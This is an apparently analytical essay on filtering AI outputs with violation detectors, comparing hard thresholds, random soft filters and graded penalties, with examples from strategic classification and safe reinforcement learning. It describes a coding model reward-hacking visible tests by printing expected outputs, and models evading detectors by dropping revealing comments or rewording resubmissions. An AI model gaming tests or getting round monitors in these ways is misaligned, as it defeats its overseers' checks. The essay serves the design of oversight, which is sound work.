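The graded penalty selects the best option at each cost C. The hard filter always chooses the moderate option, which is best only when C = 5. The soft filter chooses the bold option half the time regardless of C, so it does better than the hard filter when C is low and much worse when C is high. The soft filter never does as well as the graded penalty. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, gives the general reason. The value of a random choice is an average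 of the options' values, which can't be higher than the best of them.

When all rewards are equal, the expected-cost rule becomes a hard filter. If discarding an output is worth 0, the developer should keep it whenever q is below r/C. With C = 10, the threshold is 10% for an output worth 1 and 30% for an output worth 3, so a single threshold is right only if all outputs are worth about the same.

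Multiplying the reward by the probability of being allowed is another special case, with the penalty for a violation set equal to the reward, since r(1 − q) = r − rq. *Bayesian Optimisation for Constrained Problems* (2021) derives this rule for a user who cares only about the average outcome and gets nothing from a design that breaks the constraints. The rule makes sense when a violation is merely useless, like a failed recipe, but less sense when an AI system's violations do harm, because it ignores any harm beyond the lost reward. In the table's example, it would choose the bold option however harmful a violation was. It also goes wrong when a reward is negative, since a higher chance of violation then raises the option's score.

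Some developers can't say how large the penalty for a violation should be but can name an acceptable violation rate. The best rule still has the form r − λq, and the developer raises the penalty λ until the violation rate falls to the limit. The rule may need to break ties between options at random.

### When the probabilities are wrong

The expected-cost rule needs calibrated probabilities. A detector is calibrated if 10% of the outputs to which it assigns a 10% probability of violation really are violations, and likewise for every other probability. According to *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), acting on calibrated predictions as if they were exactly right gives the highest average payoff of any rule that uses only those predictions. The survey also proves that a miscalibrated predictor loses payoff in at least one decision task.

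*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) points out that a wrong probability does no harm if the right one would lead to the same action. At C = 5, for example, a detector could report 45% instead of 50% for the bold option, and the moderate one would still be chosen. Calibration alone also doesn't make a detector useful. Simeone notes that a predictor can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting the average rate. Such a detector would give every output the same penalty, so it wouldn't affect which one is chosen.

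A detector can lose calibration when violations become more or less common. If v is the share of outputs that are violations, the probability that a flagged output is a violation is tv/[tv + f(1 − v)]. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, this is 7.5% when v is 1% and 89% when v is 50%. Suppose a developer calibrates the detector on a model that rarely violates, and training then makes half of its outputs violations. At C = 5, the penalty for a flagged output stays at 0.37 when it should be 4.4, so an output worth 3 scores 2.6 when it should score −1.4. If the developer instead calibrates on a test set that is half violations and then uses the detector on a model that rarely violates, the penalty is too large, and the developer rejects flagged outputs that are nearly all compliant.

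A hard filter with a fixed threshold keeps the same t and f through such a change, though the threshold may no longer be the best one. The expected-cost rule can also adapt if the developer knows t and f. The share of outputs that the detector flags is tv + f(1 − v), so

v = (share flagged − f) / (t − f).

For instance, if the detector flags 17% of outputs, v is 10%. The correction fails if the model learns to evade the detector, because t then falls without the developer noticing.

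A detector can also be calibrated on average but not for the outputs that the optimiser selects. Suppose the detector assigns a 10% probability of violation to a large group of outputs, and one in ten of them is a violation, but violations are much more common among the high-reward outputs in the group.

| Reward | Share of the group | True probability of violation | Apparent value at C = 5 | True value at C = 5 |
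|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3.0 | 10% | 55% | 2.50 | 0.25 |

The rule chooses an output with a reward of 3, although outputs with a reward of 1 have three times the true value. The detector passes an ordinary calibration test, but that test ignores the rewards the rule uses to choose. The calibration survey describes a stronger requirement, multicalibration, which requires predictions to be calibrated within each of many groups. Here the groups would have to depend on the reward, and the developer would need enough labelled examples among the highest-reward outputs to check the predictions there.

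## Whether a soft filter beats both

The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that a threshold on a well-ordered score beats any gradual filter if every output is worth the same and the model doesn't adapt. Any argument for soft filters therefore has to be based on how an optimiser reacts to them.

A hard filter with a threshold of 0.48 always rejects a violation that scores 0.49 and always accepts one that scores 0.47, so an optimiser can turn certain rejection into certain acceptance with a tiny change to the output. Under a soft filter that keeps an output with score s with probability 1 − s, the same change raises the chance of acceptance only from 51% to 53%.

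A soft filter also lets a model learn from some of the answers that the detector flags. The earlier model solves a problem honestly one time in twenty, and the detector wrongly flags 39.7% of its honest programs. Screening out every flagged program leaves 61% of its groups of 16 answers without a success, compared with 44% when there is no detector. Keeping a random 40% of flagged programs would leave 54% without one.

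False alarms also do less harm under a soft filter, because some of the wrongly flagged outputs survive. But some flagged violations survive too, so the soft filter is worthwhile only if the model's reaction to it makes up for them.

### When hiding a violation costs something

The best theoretical support for a soft filter comes from strategic classification, which studies classifiers whose subjects can change their observed features. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give an example in which half of all applicants are qualified and have a feature value of 2, while the rest have a value of 1. An applicant gains 1 from being accepted, and an unqualified applicant loses 0.5 by faking a 2. If the rule accepts only 2s, every unqualified applicant fakes one, and the rule is right half the time. No other fixed rule does better.

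Now suppose the rule accepts every 2 and a random half of the 1s. Faking raises an applicant's chance of acceptance by 0.5, which equals the cost of faking, so nobody fakes. The rule accepts all the qualified applicants and rejects half of the others, so it is right 75% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to a model that can hide a violation from the detector by giving up some reward. Let c be the reward it gives up, as a fraction of the value of acceptance. If the filter keeps flagged violations with a probability below 1 − c, the model gains more by hiding them. The filter can therefore block at most a fraction c of flagged violations without giving the model a reason to hide them.

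| Cost of hiding (c) | Violations a hard filter blocks | Violations the best soft filter blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Over 100% | 100% | 100% |

A soft filter has a large advantage when hiding a violation greatly reduces its reward but still leaves it above the reward for complying. It has almost no advantage when hiding barely reduces the reward. The filter also blocks violations without necessarily deterring them. In the two-option example, violating earns a reward of 1.5 and complying earns 1.0. Suppose hiding a violation reduces its reward by 0.3. A hidden violation then earns 1.2 under a hard filter or a penalty of any size, so the policy always violates and the detector catches nothing. A soft filter that keeps 80% of flagged violations lowers the average reward for an open violation to 1.2 as well. The policy still always violates,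 but the filter blocks a fifth of its outputs.

Braverman and Garg assume that the classifier's owner publishes the rule and sticks to it, that each applicant gets one draw, that faking changes only appearances, and that features lie on a single scale. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, drop the single-scale assumption. They point out that the best randomised rule can never be worse than the best fixed one, because a fixed rule is a special case of a randomised one. Likewise, the best soft filter can never be worse than the best hard one, but this doesn't help a developer who doesn't know which soft filter is best.

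Geary and Gouk also give conditions under which randomising is strictly better. The best fixed rule must still make errors, and there must be two equally good fixed rules that no single response can game at once. Two detectors that read different features of an output might qualify, since fooling both would take a model some effort. One step in the proof treats the applicants' best response to a rule as the response that causes the most errors. That fits cases where only violators adapt, but a compliant model may also adapt to avoid false alarms, which reduces errors.

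A randomised rule like this is hard to sustain. Braverman and Garg prove that whenever one beats every fixed rule, its owner could do even better by abandoning it once the applicants have responded. In their example nobody fakes, so the owner could reject every 1 and be right every time. A university would struggle to resist doing this, but an AI developer can write the rule into the training code. The developer could also train with a soft filter and switch to a hard one after training, when the model no longer adapts. The switch would probably stop working if later models trained on the results.

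Braverman and Garg also show that adding noise to what the classifier sees can make a fixed rule more accurate, because the noise makes faking less reliable. This may partly explain why simulated detectors with random errors held up better than real ones on the LeetCode task.

### Fresh randomness and repeated attempts

AI systems break the single-draw assumption more easily than the others. If a soft filter accepts a violation 5% of the time and makes a new draw for each attempt, the probability that the violation gets through at least once in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

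| Chance of acceptance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |

A hard filter rejects the same output all 50 times it is submitted. A developer can make a soft filter equally consistent by computing its random number from the output's text and a secret key, so that identical texts always get the same verdict. Resubmitting the same text then no longer helps, but rewording it still can, because 50 trivially different versions would get 50 different random numbers.

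A better solution is to draw one number u between 0 and 1 for each task and, on every attempt at that task, keep only outputs for which k(s) is above u. Within a task this is a hard filter, but its threshold varies unpredictably from one task to the next, so the model has no fixed threshold to learn. A violation with a 5% chance of acceptance is then accepted on 5% of tasks, however often the model rewords it, unless the rewording lowers its score.

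Work on image classifiers suggests that a defence can keep much of the benefit of randomness without making new random draws for each image. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) shows that some randomised classifier outperforms any deterministic one in its model of an attacker who reacts to the classifier. Under a strong attack, the paper's randomised defence correctly classified 55% of images from the CIFAR-10 benchmark, compared with 42% for the standard defence. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows how to make a randomised classifier deterministic. The developer draws several random settings in advance and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. With enough draws, the vote performs nearly as well under attack as the randomised original. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm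 of the number of changes an attacker can make.

### What random rejection does to a training update

In reinforcement learning, a soft filter keeps each flagged answer in the update with some probability. The table uses the earlier group of four programs: an honest success, an honest failure, a flagged violation and a missed violation. The soft filter keeps the flagged program 40% of the time, and its column shows averages over that random choice.

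| | No detector | Soft filter | Screening | Penalty of 0.6 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged violation | +0.75 | +0.3 | none | +0.3 | −1.5 |
| Missed violation | +0.75 | +0.9 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +1.5 |
| **Net push towards violating** | **+1.5** | **+1.2** | **+1.0** | **+1.2** | **0** |
| **Contrast, missed minus flagged** | **0** | **0.6** | **1.0** | **0.6** | **3.0** |

The soft filter has the same average effect on this group as a penalty of 0.6. Making it stricter moves it towards screening, which acts like a penalty of 1 here, but no soft filter goes further than that. It teaches evasion less than screening does only because it discourages violations less. A developer who wants that compromise can get it from a small penalty, without the random draws. (The match holds before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and the equivalent penalty differs between groups.)

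Imposing the penalty at random has no advantage either. Suppose an answer has a detector score of 0.3. A graded penalty with a weight of 3 always subtracts 0.9. A random penalty that subtracts 3 points with probability 0.3 also subtracts 0.9 on average, so the expected update before normalisation is the same. But the random version makes the training signal less reliable, because it adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, nearly half the reward for a correct solution.

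Replacing a sharp threshold with a graded signal also has a drawback, because training then rewards even small changes that lower the detector's score. Suppose a violation scores 0.9 and five small cosmetic changes would each lower its score by 0.1. If each change occurs independently in a tenth of violations, all five occur together in one violation in 100,000. With a threshold of 0.48, a hard filter or flat penalty treats the violation the same until it has all five. A graded penalty or soft filter rewards each change separately, so training can make them common one at a time. The graded signal could instead lead the model towards honest work, if honest changes lower the score more easily than cosmetic ones.

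### A graded penalty on a coding model

Jiang and colleagues' experiments from October 2026 show both outcomes. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on programming problems and prompted it to make the visible tests pass by any means necessary. The model could cheat by printing the expected outputs. Its reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus a weight λ times a monitor's score between 0 and 1.

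One monitor, HackTrace, read the model's activations while the model wrote the code. The other, a self-report probe, read the activations after the model was asked whether it had responded truthfully. Some of the training problems had incorrect visible tests, which no honest solution could pass. The next table gives results on 60 held-out problems, averaged over evaluations in the first 120 steps.

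| Penalty weight | Cheating among passes, HackTrace | Cheating among passes, self-report | Honest passes per attempt, HackTrace | Honest passes per attempt, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 82% | 8% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 53% | 10% | 17% |
| 1 | 30% | 39% | 23% | 21% |
| 10 | 3% | 4% | 27% | 29% |

In all settings with a weight of 2 or 10, the HackTrace penalty reduced cheating from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%. Honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%.

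The reward for a detected cheat explains most of this pattern. At a weight of 0.5, HackTrace gave passing cheats an average score of 0.88, so they still earned 0.56, while failed attempts earned about −0.08. With the same scores, cheating would earn less than failing only at weights above about 1.4. Yet at a weight of 0.5, the self-report probe penalized cheats less but reduced cheating more, which Jiang and colleagues don't explain. With longer training at a weight of 1 (steps 260 to 360), cheating fell to zero with HackTrace but made up 51% of passes with the self-report probe.

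The self-report penalty could greatly reduce the reward for honest code. In one setting at a weight of 10, it subtracted an average of 1.99 points from honest passing solutions late in the first 120 steps, twice what they earned for passing. Only 2.9% of those solutions scored 0.5 or more, so a flat penalty with a threshold of 0.5 would have spared nearly all of them. As training continued, submissions with no code rose from 41% of attempts at step 120 to 90% at step 360. HackTrace subtracted only 0.05 points from honest solutions in that setting, and a self-report probe trained on more complete labels avoided the decline.

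A run with a simpler detector shows how a model can lower the detector's score while still cheating. The detector judged programs by the words they contained, and at first it ranked cheating programs above honest ones 96% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues used its score as the penalty, that figure fell to 14% by step 240, and cheating returned to 46% of the passing solutions in training. The model had mostly stopped writing comments in its cheating programs, where they had often revealed the shortcut. Deleting a comment doesn't reduce the reward, so the theory of strategic classification again predicts almost no benefit from a soft filter. HackTrace, which was not used in that run, still flagged 96% of the cheating programs.

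Jiang and colleagues found that a graded penalty can work very well with an accurate monitor and a large enough weight. They didn't test a flat penalty or any kind of filter, so their results don't show that the grading was responsible.

### Shields for uncertain sensors

Research on safe reinforcement learning comes closer to comparing soft and hard filters. A shield is a filter that checks an agent's action before it is carried out. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) multiply the probability of each action by the probability that it is safe, then rescale the results to add up to 1. This gives the same distribution as a soft filter that keeps each proposed action with probability equal to its chance of being safe, and draws again after a rejection.

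Suppose a car's sensor reports an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, and accelerating into an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time. Accelerating then has a 28% chance of being safe. If braking is always safe and the policy would otherwise accelerate or brake with equal probability, the soft shield reduces the probability of accelerating from 50% to 22%. A hard shield rounds the 80% up to 100% and forbids accelerating. If the sensor reports a 40% chance of an obstacle, the hard shield rounds it down to zero and leaves the probability of accelerating at 50%, while the soft shield reduces it to 39%.

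Yang and colleagues tested the two shields in two grid games and a car-racing game, with five random seeds. They also tested a hard shield that accepted any action with a small fixed probability. All the shields used the same sensors, which were more than 99% accurate in the noisy condition. With noisy sensors, the soft shield had 24.5% fewer violations over training than the hard shield and 13.5% fewer than the hard shield with random acceptance. It also earned slightly higher rewards than either.

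These results look like good evidence for soft filters, but the soft shield's violations were also 25.7% lower than the hard shield's when the sensors were perfect. Better handling of detector errors therefore can't explain most of the gap. The hard shield had two other disadvantages:

- Its training updates treated the accepted actions as if the unshielded policy had chosen them, which can stop the policy from reaching the best safe behaviour.
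- In the racing game, the sensors didn't capture the car's momentum. The hard shield relied on them completely and caused 18% more violations than having no shield, even with perfect readings.

The soft shield was also trained with a penalty, a loss for policies that were likely to be unsafe. With noisy sensors, it had 15.5% fewer violations with that loss than without it. By rough arithmetic, the soft shield without the loss would have had only about 10% fewer violations than the hard one.

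At the acceptance rates the researchers selected for safety, random acceptance led to fewer violations on average than the plain hard shield, with a large improvement in the racing game. But raising the rate generally increased violations, and Yang and colleagues conclude that simply randomising the policy doesn't help it cope with noise.

Better information about danger helped as much as softening did. In one of the grid games, having the soft shield look two steps ahead instead of one lowered violations from 0.82 to 0.65 on the paper's scale, and three steps lowered them to 0.57. Looking further ahead soon required too much computation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) address this by training a model to estimate the chance that a whole sequence of actions will finish safely. In a simulated city, training with this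 model was considerably safer than with the step-by-step soft shield, and task performance was the same. This improves the detector, but doesn't show how a hard filter with the same estimates would have done.

### Choosing experiments by their chance of success

A more direct comparison comes from Bayesian optimisation. As in the cookie example, researchers often weight each experiment's expected improvement by its probability of meeting the constraints. In *Bayesian Optimization with Inequality Constraints*, Gardner, Kusner and colleagues (2014) helped establish this method and showed it could find good solutions even when few options were feasible.

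*Anubis* (Hickman, Tom and colleagues, 2025) compared this weighting with a hard filter, using the same type of learned classifier for both. The filter considered only experiments whose probability of success was above a threshold. The study also tested a penalty-like method that used no classifier and recorded each failed experiment as if it had given the worst result so far. One task was to find a suitable solar-cell material among 1,276 candidates, most of them unstable. Another was to find the best drug molecule among 270, some of which chemists could not make. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

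| | Weighting | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 | Worst-result penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar-cell candidates tried before success | 5.0% | 4.1% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| Solar-cell experiments that failed | 85.4% | 74.8% | 78.5% | 80.4% |
| Drug candidates tried before success | 8.0% | 10.9% | 16.2% | 11.9% |
| Drug experiments that failed | 27.6% | 27.8% | 19.9% | 25.4% |

Weighting was faster on the drug task, while the 0.5 threshold was better on both measures for solar cells. The threshold also ranked slightly ahead of weighting on three of four mathematical test functions with continuous inputs. The weighting method was itself partly a threshold, because it treated all probabilities above 50% alike. The researchers found that this kept the search from getting stuck in safe regions.

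The penalty had the fewest failures on three of those four functions but searched less effectively. Recording a failure as a terrible result also lowers the predictions for similar experiments, including good ones. This matters because the best design typically lies on the boundary between what works and what doesn't, as Tian, Zuniga and colleagues observe in *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints*. Weighting has trouble there too, because the combined probability approaches zero at the edge of the constraints, according to *Fast and Accurate Bayesian Optimization with Pre-trained Transformers for Constrained Engineering Problems* (2024). If a design has a 50% chance of meeting each of four independent constraints, weighting multiplies its value by only about 6%.

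*Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) recommends combining the two designs by removing options that break known hard constraints, such as unsafe temperatures, before the search begins, and weighting the rest by probability. Laboratory experience applies only partly to AI training. Each failed experiment gives the classifier a true label, which it can use to correct its mistakes. A detector in reinforcement learning usually gets no such correction when it misses a violation.

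### When a soft filter is the better choice

No published experiment seems to compare random acceptance with screening and penalties using the same detector at several error rates. Wong and colleagues' LeetCode task would suit such an experiment because it already has simulated detectors at three levels of accuracy. The only new condition would be to keep a random share of the flagged answers.

Until someone runs that test, the claim that soft filters dominate has little support. With a fixed population of equally valuable outputs, a correctly ordered threshold is at least as good as a soft filter. When outputs differ in value and the probabilities are reliable, a graded penalty does better than either kind of filter. With repeated attempts, a soft filter that makes a new random draw each time can be much worse than a hard one, although drawing only once per task fixes most of the problem.

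A soft filter is most likely to beat both a hard filter and a soft penalty when the optimiser learns. It can do so if the model must give up a substantial part of its reward to hide a violation and the developer sets the acceptance probability to match, but a developer will rarely know in advance how much reward the model would give up. If hiding takes little reward away, or the detector has a blind spot, the soft filter lets hidden violations through just as a hard filter does, and also lets through some visible ones.
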